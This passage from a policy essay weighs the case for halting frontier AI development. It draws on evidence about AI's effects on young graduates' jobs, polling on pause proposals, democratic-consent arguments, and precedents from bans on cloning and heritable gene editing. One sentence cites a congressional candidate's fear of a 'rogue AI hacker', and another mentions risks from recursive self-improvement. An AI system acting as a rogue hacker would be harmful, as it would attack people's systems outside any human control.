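Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at American unemployment in June, July and August 2026. The rate for recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed was nearly two points higher, but it didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

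AI could have made junior office jobs scarcer without raising unemployment, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop instead counts as employed. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, unemployment has risen over three years for young workers both with and without degrees, which suggests the cause is a weak labor market rather than AI.

Studies of other countries also disagree. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports figures for Germany and the European Union. Bertheau's *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026) discusses a French study he co-wrote. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* covers Canada.

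| Place and researchers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, ifo Institute | Full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed jobs, since the third quarter of 2022 | Down 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000 |
| France, HEC Paris and Banque de France | Permanent hires aged 21 to 29, since late 2022 | Down 28.3% in the most exposed jobs and 7.5% in the least exposed |
| European Union, Eurofound | Share of newly hired young people who entered jobs with high AI use | Up from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025 |
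| Canada, Statistics Canada | Monthly hiring rate for ages 15 to 29, 2022 to 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs AI might replace, and 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure |

In Canada, unlike in France, hiring fell more in the jobs that AI can't easily do. The German figure, which ifo published in November 2026, may partly reflect longer education or fewer young people. In October the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

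Together, the studies indicate that AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some office jobs but has probably not yet caused large-scale unemployment.

### What these comparisons can show

Economists cannot randomly assign AI to occupations, so they compare jobs exposed to AI with other jobs and assume that, without AI, both would have changed in the same way. The pandemic trends are a good reason to doubt that assumption.

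An employment gap between two groups also doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. If exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and AI leads five to move from exposed to unexposed occupations, the groups then employ 95 and 105. That is a gap of almost 10 percent, though nobody is out of work. If AI instead cut hiring equally in both groups, there would be no gap, however many jobs were lost.

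Comparing firms raises a different problem because it may not show how AI affects employment overall. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study by Ramp and Revelio Labs of more than 21,000 American firms, in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent in the two years after adopting it. Growing firms may buy more of everything, including AI, and the heaviest spenders may have taken business from rivals that cut staff.

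Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect on employment so far would be of little use in predicting the effect of much stronger systems. The number of workers a firm needs is the amount it sells multiplied by the labor in each unit. Suppose AI halves the labor per unit and the price falls. If customers then buy three times as much, the firm needs 50 percent more workers, but if they buy only one and a half times as much, it needs 25 percent fewer. If AI does all the work, the labor per unit is zero, so the firm needs no workers however much it sells.

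Earlier technologies also created new kinds of work that people did better than machines. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say that earlier waves of technology led to continued employment and rising real wages, but they make no forecast for AI. The three economists quoted in OPB's story disagree about how much effect AI has had so far, but all three signed a July 2026 open letter warning of a very large economic transformation.

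Executives have made the boldest forecasts. Sanders's bill quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying that AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Payroll records up to June 2026 show nothing close to that. But if it did happen, governments that waited for payroll records to confirm it would have very little time to respond.

### What a training halt would change for workers

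If AI caused part of the 19 percent gap, it did so through models that had already been trained. Sterri and Skjelbred believe that current models can partly replace people in much knowledge work, and that businesses have been slow to adopt them. A training halt would therefore limit later displacement but do little for workers who lose their jobs in the next few years, the people advocates of a temporary halt most want to help.

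A long halt could also leave AI able to do beginners' work but not experts' work. Lambert and Schindler warn that if firms keep hiring fewer beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced staff. Firms would have more reason to train beginners if they knew AI wouldn't replace experts, but each would still prefer to let its competitors pay for the training.

Banning deployment would protect current workers much better. Sterri and Skjelbred object that investors would keep funding stronger models while waiting for the ban to end, and that employers would then adopt those models all at once. This is a good objection to banning deployment alone, but not to banning training as well.

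### Taxes, wage insurance, ownership and limits on use

Governments can help workers without stopping the development of AI, but the available measures work in different circumstances.

Taxes on AI would raise money but probably save few jobs. If AI does a task for $1 that costs an employer $50 in wages, a 20 percent tax raises the price to $1.20, and the employer still replaces the worker. The tax would need to be enormous to change that decision, and a tax that large would also discourage the uses of AI that make workers more productive. A government could spend the revenue on retraining or a basic income.

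Wage insurance pays workers part of the lost pay if they have to take a lower-paid job. Someone who earned $60,000 and now earns $40,000 might receive half the difference, $10,000 a year, for a few years. It rewards people for returning to work quickly and would help the workers who are losing out now, but it wouldn't help anybody if there were no other jobs to take.

Shared ownership gives the public a stake in AI companies, for example through a national fund that pays everyone a dividend. It still works if human labor becomes worthless, but it does little until then. If AI companies made $100 billion a year in profit and paid a quarter of it to the public, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $74 a year. If profits were a hundred times larger, each would get about $7,400.

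Laws or union contracts could limit the use of AI by requiring a person to do or approve certain work. Unlike a training halt, these limits would apply to existing models. The payroll evidence suggests limiting AI that automates work but not AI that assists workers. However, an employer can use one subscription for both, and inspectors would struggle to tell them apart.

Taxes, insurance and limits on use seem to be better responses than a training halt to the displacement economists can see today. If AI could do nearly every job, only shared ownership and a basic income would still provide people with an income. The argument from jobs therefore best supports keeping AI below that level until such arrangements exist, and doesn't support stopping the next, slightly better model.

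### Growth, wages and speed

A halt would also have a downside for workers, because delaying automation would delay any wage gains as well as the losses. Some workers already seem to benefit. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that employment of people over 40 has grown slightly faster in occupations where people use AI mainly as an assistant.

Advocates of a temporary halt can accept all this but argue that the speed of change matters. Suppose 3 percent of the workers in an occupation retire or leave each year. If AI reduces the need for workers by 2 percent a year, employers can adjust by filling only one vacancy in three, without dismissing anyone. If it reduces the need by 10 percent a year, they have to dismiss about 7 percent of their workers each year. Even the slower change is hard on beginners, who depend on those vacancies, and this is close to the pattern in the American payroll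 data.

UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that workers the bank classified as probably displaced by AI since 2025 searched for work about a month longer than other laid-off workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The classification is an inference from each worker's occupation, industry and whether the employer had abolished the position. The bank also judged the effects comparable to those of earlier technologies, which weakens the case for treating AI differently so far.

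Sterri and Skjelbred say that people may not bother to retrain if they expect AI to take over the new job before they are ready to do it, a problem earlier workers faced less often. A halt could reassure them, but only if it lasted long enough. If a two-year course costs someone $30,000 in fees and lost wages and then raises her pay by $6,000 a year, it takes five more years to pay for itself. She would need to believe that AI won't take over the new job for about seven years after she starts the course, so a six-month pause would be almost useless to her.

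A seven-year halt is much harder to justify than wage insurance, which could pay a displaced worker from the day she took a worse job. The argument from the speed of displacement would become much stronger if layoffs began to exceed normal turnover across many occupations at once, because retraining and insurance both work only if some jobs remain open.

Permanent refusal needs a different argument, since a country whose machines did almost everything could share the proceeds. The argument would have to be that people need work for its own sake, or that they would lose their political influence without it. Many people value their work, but many others would happily give it up if they kept the same income. The argument from influence is more persuasive, and it could justify keeping the ceiling until people had some other secure source of power.

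## Opinion polls and the argument from democratic consent

If AI could cost many people their jobs or their influence over the state, it seems reasonable to ask them first. According to the argument from democratic consent, a few companies are imposing serious risks and possibly irreversible changes on people who never agreed to them, and should stop developing frontier AI until those people agree.

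The argument from democratic consent applies to any effects of AI that are large, contested and hard for anyone to avoid, so it does not depend on a forecast of sudden takeover. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan in 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Common Dreams. He named two risks that humans would cause, a bioweapon and authoritarians using AI to entrench themselves, along with a rogue AI hacker, and said that even a 5 percent chance of any of them was too much.

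### Consent to a risk that someone else imposes

Consent to frontier AI is more like consent to fluoride in a town's water than consent to an operation. A patient can refuse an operation, but a town's residents all drink the same water, so they have to decide collectively. Similarly, people can refuse to use a chatbot, but they can't opt out of AI's effects on the job market or a pandemic it might help cause.

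The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that ordinary life would be impossible if each person could veto every risk that others impose on them. He thinks people may expose one another to risks as part of a fair system that also benefits those exposed. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but they all get to use the roads. AI doesn't clearly pass this test, since a company's shareholders stand to gain far more than a clerk who loses her job. However, a government could make the system fairer by sharing the gains, without halting AI development.

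The philosopher Robert Goodin examined the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He concluded that, taken seriously, it would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. A worldwide vote would be absurd for a new bus route, but much less so for a technology that could change every country's economy and defences.

It is harder to show that companies should stop before anyone votes. If a city lets a company rent out electric scooters and residents hate them, the council can ban them a year later. But once a company has published a model's weights, a vote can't recall them. The case for stopping before a vote therefore depends on irreversibility. Like the case against misuse, it applies to training only if theft or secret use is likely.

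A halt also affects people who haven't agreed to it, and its effects can be as irreversible as anything a company might do. For example, a patient may die before a delayed drug arrives.

### Volker Türk's letter

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, set out much of this argument in an open letter to governments and companies on 14 September 2026. He wrote that no company should decide alone which risks "the world must accept", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He added that people now entering adulthood will inherit the consequences of decisions they had no say in.

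Most of the harms he lists don't involve a takeover, and some, such as discrimination and intrusive surveillance, are already happening. He also warned that failures of AI agents could leave whole populations without drinking water, heating or banking, according to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (in Greek).

But Türk mainly asks for governance. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* gives the fullest account of his demands. He wants independent experts to test what AI agents can do, with access to the models and their documentation. Companies would have to report serious incidents, which an independent body could investigate immediately. Identifiable humans would remain responsible for whatever an AI agent does.

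In one demand that comes close to a halt, Türk says companies should immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Lifting the limit would depend on technical safety, not on anyone's consent. The Future of Life Institute's policy director made the same demand two weeks later, judging by the title of Brakel (2026), *We must pressure AI companies*.

A week before the letter, Türk had asked countries to agree on "red lines", things AI should never be allowed to do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Companies could keep developing AI as long as they did not cross them. To give more people a say, he relies on meetings such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. Campaigners who cite him as a supporter of a general halt therefore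 overstate his position.

### Where PauseAI's 64 and 69 percent come from

PauseAI says that 64 to 69 percent of the American public supports a pause. The higher figure matches a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 69 percent supported the pause, 13 percent opposed it, and 18 percent weren't sure.

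The 64 percent figure is harder to trace. No pause question in PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* has that result. The closest match is in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which summarises a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. That survey found 64 percent support for a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans. It also found 69 percent support for a six-month pause, so it may be the source of both figures. If the 64 percent comes from this survey, it measures support for the data center ban rather than for a pause.

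PulseAugur's *US adults favor strong AI regulation, pause on superhuman systems* also reports a figure of 64 percent, the share of 2,000 surveyed adults who thought nobody should develop AI at or above human level until it is proven safe and controllable. The survey appears to be one the Future of Life Institute published in late 2025. If so, it can't be PauseAI's source, because PauseAI was already citing the figure in October 2024.

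PauseAI still gave this range in April 2026. At best, then, its evidence is three years old and concerns a six-month pause, while PauseAI proposes a pause with no fixed end.

### How wording and sponsors change the result

In 2023 pollsters asked about similar pauses in several ways, and AI Impacts, a research group, compared the results. YouGov found 58 percent support when its question did not mention the technology leaders. Rethink Priorities, another research group, polled 2,444 adults that April and found 51 percent support after giving them arguments on both sides. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found 49 percent support for a "legally enforced" pause.

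Later polls covered more advanced systems. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults about a proposal that the question attributed to "some experts". In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Common Dreams.

| Pollster and date | What people considered | For | Against |
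|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Six-month pause, after hearing that technology leaders want it | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Six-month pause, with no background | 58% | 23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Pause on AI research, after arguments for and against | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulation is stronger | 67% | 16% |
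| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

In every version, more people were for than against. But in 2023 alone, support varied by 20 points, while the sampling error in polls of this size is about three points or less. Since no two polls in the table used the same question, we can't tell from them whether support has grown.

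Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. AI Impacts lists two YouGov results for a six-month pause, with 56 and 80 percent support. About a quarter of people took no side in the first, while almost everyone took a side in the second, probably because they had no "not sure" option. Counting only people who took a side would raise support in the first from 56 to 74 percent.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 71 percent supported regulation that slows AI development, so at most 29 percent opposed it. Yet when asked whether they opposed such regulation, 37 percent said yes.

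The most useful comparison is between yes-or-no questions and choices among several policies. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. Three months later, 68 percent backed a bill that includes a permanent ban on superintelligence. Both results can be accurate, since the first shows which policy voters like best and the second shows whether they prefer the bill to nothing. The bill also combines a pause with the ban, so someone who wanted only the pause had to give one answer for both.

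In the survey that PulseAugur describes, 73 percent wanted slow, heavily regulated development, similar to the testing of medicines. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine until they have shown that it works and is reasonably safe. For AI, a similar rule could effectively halt releases, but it wouldn't necessarily stop training.

Most of the organisations asking these questions have their own position. AI Impacts describes the AI Policy Institute as favouring caution and says Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may have agendas too. Yet the lowest figure in the table comes from the AI Policy Institute, so wording seems to matter more than who pays for the poll. Sponsors may have more influence on how the results are summarised. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) claimed in April that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development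 and deployment", which is hard to reconcile with the AI Policy Institute's results two months later.

### Support in a poll and priority at an election

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave some indication of how much these opinions matter to voters. About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI.

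CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which over half of voters called data centers a major factor and most thought AI does more harm than good. But most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Much of the opposition to data centers comes from concerns about the local environment and resources, so it is weak evidence of support for a training halt.

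A politician who ignores the 68 percent therefore probably loses few votes. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI's organisers describe encountering this problem when a member of the European Parliament agreed with them but said she couldn't act without public support.

But people who vote on the price of groceries haven't agreed to superintelligence, even if AI is a low priority for them. They have one vote to cover every issue, and there may be no candidate who shares their views on both. That is a reason to put the question of superintelligence to them separately.

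### Governments that refuse and people who have no vote

The strongest objection is that elected governments have already decided, and a poll doesn't outrank an election. Trump and other Republicans opposed a slowdown in September, and the British government rejected a ban on superintelligence.

Polls alone cannot justify a halt. But Congress has passed no law authorising superintelligence either, and companies can develop it without one unless legislators act. Supporters of a halt can fairly ask for a recorded vote if they would accept losing it.

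A vote in Congress would still leave out most of the people affected, since only about 4 percent of the world's population lives in the United States. PauseAI's list includes surveys of the general public only from the United States, Britain and Germany. People in poorer countries, where AI might give medical advice to those who have no doctor, could view a halt differently. China's government doesn't answer to voters in competitive elections, and its state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a tactic to keep America ahead, according to Newsbeast. A halt that a few rich countries imposed on everyone else would also lack consent.

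PauseAI gives a partial answer in its April 2026 text, under which a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one, or object to the values its developers gave it. Who could use this veto depends on what counts as sufficiently large. If a third of the UN's 193 members were enough, the 65 smallest, with only about 1 percent of the world's people, could block a system. If the rule were a third of the world's population, India and China could block one alone. Requiring both thresholds would prevent either outcome.

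If a well-informed public voted to go ahead with development, the argument from consent would give no reason to stop. Someone who wants a halt because of pandemics or war shouldn't rely on it, because a vote wouldn't reduce those risks. Türk says nobody should have to surrender their human rights for the sake of progress. On that view, a majority couldn't vote away a minority's rights.

### What "strong public buy-in" would require

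The Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public buy-in a condition for lifting its proposed prohibition but does not define buy-in. It could be measured only once there was a concrete proposal, because people cannot give informed consent to superintelligence without knowing who would control it and what everyone else would gain from it.

Polls could then track support, as long as officials fixed the wording in advance. One safeguard is to ask half the sample whether they support the proposal and the other half whether they oppose it, because the two questions can give different estimates of support. In the Sentience Institute's results, counting supporters directly gives 71 percent, but if 37 percent are opposed, support can't exceed 63 percent. The proposal would pass a 60 percent threshold either way, but whether it passed a 65 percent threshold would depend on which question was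 used.

Officials would also need to allow for sampling error. With about 1,500 respondents and a margin of three points, a poll would need a result of at least 63 percent to meet a 60 percent threshold. Holding several polls over a year or more would make it harder for one frightening incident, or one expensive advertising campaign by an AI company, to decide the outcome.

Even a careful poll records answers that people give in a few seconds, with nothing at stake. A citizens' assembly, in which a randomly chosen group hears from experts over several weekends and then votes, would show what people think once they have considered the question. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The assembly could include teenagers, who can't vote but would live longest with the result. Neither polls nor assemblies have any legal authority, so the final decision would have to be made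 by a referendum or a vote in parliament. Polls would be most useful as a trigger, with a year of support above a set threshold obliging parliament to vote.

Obtaining democratic consent might take a year or two, much less than the decades that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty might last. A parliament can also vote while development continues. So if consent is the only ground for a halt, the halt needs to cover only the steps that a later vote couldn't undo, such as publishing the weights of a much more capable model.

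## Bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing as precedents

Governments have sometimes stopped a technology before anybody used it, mainly because people thought its use would be wrong. Many countries forbid reproductive cloning, which would produce a child with the same genes as another person, and heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the child's descendants inherit the change too. They forbid both though hardly anyone expected either to kill millions of people.

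### Cloning, from Dolly to the United Nations

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell and the only lamb to come from 277 attempts. Eleven months later the Council of Europe, which then had 40 member states, opened for signature a protocol that prohibits creating a person genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol took effect in March 2001.

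The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) defends the ban on human cloning mainly on grounds of dignity. It argues that cloning makes a child an instrument of other people's plans, and that nobody should fix another person's genes in advance. It adds that cloning would be unjustified even if the child were not used as an instrument. On this reasoning, no safety data could lift the ban. Some governments had more practical reasons. According to the United Nations record of a 2005 debate, India doubted that cloning was safe or useful, and France feared dangerous experiments.

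The protocol allows scientists to clone cells, and the drafters left research on embryos to a separate agreement. Britain hadn't signed, but its government said in 1999 that British law already contained the same principles, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament. In 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the law didn't cover cloned embryos, and Parliament passed a specific ban within weeks.

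The UN failed to agree on a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning, even though nobody there defended the practice. France and Germany proposed a treaty in 2001. According to The Washington Times (2005), it had broad support until the Bush administration pushed to also ban cloning embryos for medical research. Costa Rica, Italy and others agreed with the Americans that such research takes human lives, while Britain and others wanted to allow it under strict controls. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain, China, India, Japan and South Korea all voted against it, and several of them said it wouldn't change what their scientists could do.

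The proposed UN treaty against human reproductive cloning failed because some governments insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for research, which others rejected. Campaigners for a treaty on superintelligence could make the same mistake if they insisted that it also cover data centers or every large training run.

### Heritable editing, from Oviedo to He Jiankui

The Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on biomedicine, prohibited heritable gene editing fifteen years before CRISPR made precise editing cheap. Article 13 allows doctors to alter a person's genome to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, but not in order to change the genes of descendants. Most EU countries have ratified the convention, and Germany, Canada and Australia have their own statutes against heritable editing, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024).

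*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found 96 with relevant policies. No country allowed anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Only 23 prohibited editing embryos in the laboratory, while 11 explicitly permitted it and most of the rest had no rule about it.

As CRISPR spread, scientists began to call for a halt. Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-editing company, and his co-authors suggested a voluntary moratorium on editing human reproductive cells. According to Medical Brief's *'Don't edit the human germ line' call*, they worried about ethics, safety and a public backlash against treatments that change only the patient. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety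 problems and society broadly agreed. Ten years later, the Statement on Superintelligence set nearly the same two conditions for lifting the ban it proposed.

Another concern was that the child could not consent. *Bioethical issues in genome editing by CRISPR-Cas9 technology* points out that it is unclear who could consent on behalf of an edited child, or how anyone could inform that person of risks that nobody understands yet. This objection is weak on its own, because no child consents to being conceived by any method. It is stronger when the method is dangerous and the danger would pass to the child's own children.

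In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. At the time China forbade this only through guidelines, which are easier to change and harder to enforce than laws, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. A court nevertheless sent him to prison for three years, and China has since made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

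*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* records that, just after his announcement, the organisers of a second summit said that trials were still too risky but that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" toward them. Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Feng Zhang and colleagues were more cautious, and in March 2019 they called for a global moratorium in a text partly reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. They said they did not mean a permanent ban. Governments would voluntarily allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, justified the particular use and established that its society broadly agreed.

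### The position in 2025 and 2026

Five years later, no country had approved heritable editing, and in May 2025 three scientific and industry societies called for a ten-year moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) quotes one of their leaders as saying that the tools to make it safe don't exist and won't for at least a decade. The societies' statement has no legal force, but it asks universities and funders to deny rewards to scientists who break the moratorium, and suppliers to deny them equipment.

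Several American companies want to go ahead anyway. Preventive has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Phoenix's Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Bootstrap Bio closed because it couldn't raise more money, and Manhattan Genomics closed after its founders quarrelled. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), she says she hopes to produce enough data to persuade Congress to change the law. The Food and Drug Administration would have to approve any trial, and Congress currently bars it from considering trials that use edited embryos.

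| | Human cloning | Heritable gene editing |
|---|---|---|
| What the bans stop | The birth of a cloned child | A pregnancy with an edited embryo |
| What many countries still allow | Cloning cells, and sometimes embryos for research | Laboratory research on embryos, and editing a patient's other cells |
| Who enforces them | National courts and regulators | National courts and regulators |
| Known violations | None proven, though a company linked to a UFO religion claimed one in 2002 | He Jiankui's, which he announced himself |
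| Result so far | Held | Held, with one known breach |

Inspectors didn't uncover He's experiment, so the lack of other known cases is only moderate evidence that there are none.

### Whether the bans or something else stopped these technologies

A ban can appear to work because few people want what it forbids. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose a healthy one instead of editing. If one parent carries a single copy of a harmful dominant mutation, each embryo has a 50 percent chance of not inheriting it. With five embryos, the chance that at least one is free of the mutation is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. Editing would mainly help couples who get very few embryos, or whose embryos would all be affected. NPR interviewed one couple who got a single healthy embryo from several rounds of IVF and lost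 it in a miscarriage.

Technical difficulty also matters. A June 2026 news summary from the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), one of the three societies, mentions work in which a newer form of editing fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others. Cloning a person would presumably involve many failed pregnancies, as cloning a sheep did.

Some evidence suggests that the bans also had an effect. Tie is trying to change American law, which she would have little reason to do if it weren't in her way. Preventive has considered working in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian summary of other outlets' reporting. Bootstrap's trouble raising money could also be due to the bans, since investors avoid products that are illegal to sell, but it could reflect low demand instead. The law has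 probably delayed heritable editing by some years, while cloning would probably have been very rare even without a law.

The kind of ethical objection that stopped unpopular reproductive technologies did little to stop IVF. In the early 1970s the ethicists Paul Ramsey and Leon Kass opposed IVF as an experiment on children who couldn't consent, much the same complaint that people now make about gene editing. But many infertile couples wanted it and had no alternative, and after 1978 the babies turned out healthy. In 2023 IVF accounted for about 96,000 births in the United States, or 2.6 percent of the total, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

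### How frontier AI differs

| | Cloning and heritable editing | Frontier AI | Compared with the bans, an AI halt is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Small: Preventive raised about $30 million | Tens of billions of dollars a year in research by early 2024 | Harder |
| Able actors | Probably hundreds of laboratories, few of them willing | At most a few dozen companies, nearly all of them willing | Easier to police, harder to agree |
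| Visibility | A dish, a microscope and an ordinary clinic | Large clusters of specialised chips | Easier, until training needs fewer chips |
| Substitutes | Embryo screening, and gene therapy for patients | Existing models and specialised ones | Harder, since the substitutes improve more slowly |
| Military use | Almost none | Weapons, intelligence, hacking | Much harder |

Most of these differences affect the premise that a halt can hold. Governments failed to write a cloning treaty, but they did not need one. A cloned child in one country would not threaten its neighbours, so each parliament could legislate at its own pace. With AI, a country that stops alone may fall behind a military rival. On the other hand, cloning bans were enforceable without anything like the global police state that Barnett fears from a long AI ban.

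Less is lost in a halt when the halted technology has substitutes, so less severe harm can justify one. Substitutes also explain who supported the moratorium on heritable editing. Many members of the three societies develop gene therapies that patients can't pass on to their children. A scandal over edited babies could damage that business, so the moratorium protected it. No leading AI company has a comparable reason to want a halt, though a maker of specialised models might.

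The comparison is weakest on the premise that the halted activity increases the harm. Opponents of cloning think that making the cloned child is itself wrong, so a ban on it needs no theory about later events. Training an AI model usually isn't wrong in itself, and people object instead to what its owner or users might do with it. Training is probably closest to laboratory research on embryos, which most countries leave alone, and deployment is closest to a pregnancy. The precedents therefore support a ban on a particular use, such as letting AI launch weapons, more directly than they support a halt to training. A model that can suffer would be an exception, because training it might wrong the model itself.

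Leaving research alone also helped make the delay useful. Scientists kept improving editing methods while nobody could use them to make babies, so newer methods are more accurate than the one He Jiankui used. A halt on AI training, by contrast, would stop some of the work that might show whether more capable models are safe.

### Aguirre's forgone technologies

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) uses these cases to argue that AI progress is not inevitable. He lists human cloning, heritable engineering, eugenics and advanced bioweapons among the technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. He wants to indefinitely limit the computation used to train a model and how fast it runs, at about the level of the strongest systems of early 2024.

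The list is evidence against the claim that people always build whatever they can, but its last two items are weaker examples. Several countries practised eugenics for decades before giving it up. The Soviet Union ran a large secret bioweapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and bioweapons are the only item on the list with an obvious military use.

Besides citing precedents, Aguirre argues that governments could enforce a limit on computation through very few companies, because one firm makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and another makes almost all of those chips. He also thinks people could get most of the benefits of AI below the limit. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation in training as GPT-4. He concedes that faster chips and better algorithms would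 weaken the limit over time.

These are better arguments than the precedents, but the limit is now harder to defend. Parliaments banned cloning before it had customers. Companies have since built models well above Aguirre's limit, and people use them for work. A ban on superintelligence alone would be closer to the cloning bans, because nobody sells superintelligence yet.

### Barnett's warning about indefinite bans

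Matthew Barnett distinguishes moratoriums that were lifted quickly, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, from those that became indefinite bans. He puts human cloning and heritable gene editing in the second group.

The dates seem to support him. The proposed moratorium on editing was five years in 2019 and ten in 2025. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* against any use for "at least the next 10 years", which pushes the earliest end date to 2036. The American bar on FDA review is an even better example. Congress first passed it in 2015 as part of an annual spending law, so it expires unless legislators renew it, which they keep doing.

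But the proposed moratoriums on editing didn't turn into bans. Europe's ban, in the Oviedo Convention, came more than twenty years before the 2019 and 2025 calls for a temporary global halt. The cloning protocol had no end date either. Smith and Hunt also give a reason for waiting that has little to do with inertia, which is that scientists still can't rule out unintended changes to an embryo's genes. Extending a moratorium is a failure only if its exit conditions have been met or can never be met.

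The 1974 pause shows how a halt can end. Scientists who could combine the DNA of different species worried that they might create a dangerous microbe, and asked colleagues to put off certain experiments. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to match the precautions to the risk of each experiment, and the American government issued guidelines in 1976. They could reduce the risk of microbes escaping by building better laboratories. Whether cloning violates dignity is not a technical problem, and "broad societal consensus" is nearly as hard to establish. A halt on ethical grounds alone is therefore likely to last until opinion changes. Advocates of a temporary AI halt should choose exit conditions that someone can check, such as secure weights or a vote in parliament.

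### What a few chosen cases can prove

The halt on human cloning is enough to refute the claim that no technology can ever be halted, but it is only weak evidence of how often halts succeed. If campaigners had tried to stop 50 technologies and succeeded with five, a list of the five would look impressive even though the success rate was 10 percent. Aguirre lists successes because he is arguing against inevitability, and Barnett's examples are all moratoriums that were adopted. Neither counts the campaigns that failed, such as the one against IVF.

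Human cloning and heritable gene editing also both have low demand and no military value, which favour a ban, so they can't show how a ban would fare without those conditions. Bans on a technology that buyers already want, such as the city bans on facial recognition, are a better test.

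## City bans on facial recognition and local halts on data centers

Unlike human cloning, facial recognition and data centers already had eager buyers when governments began to stop them. Facial recognition bans resemble a deployment restriction because they stop one use of AI. A halt on data centers could also slow training because it limits computing power. Officials mostly gave ordinary reasons for these measures, such as privacy, noise and electricity bills.

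### What the facial recognition bans cover

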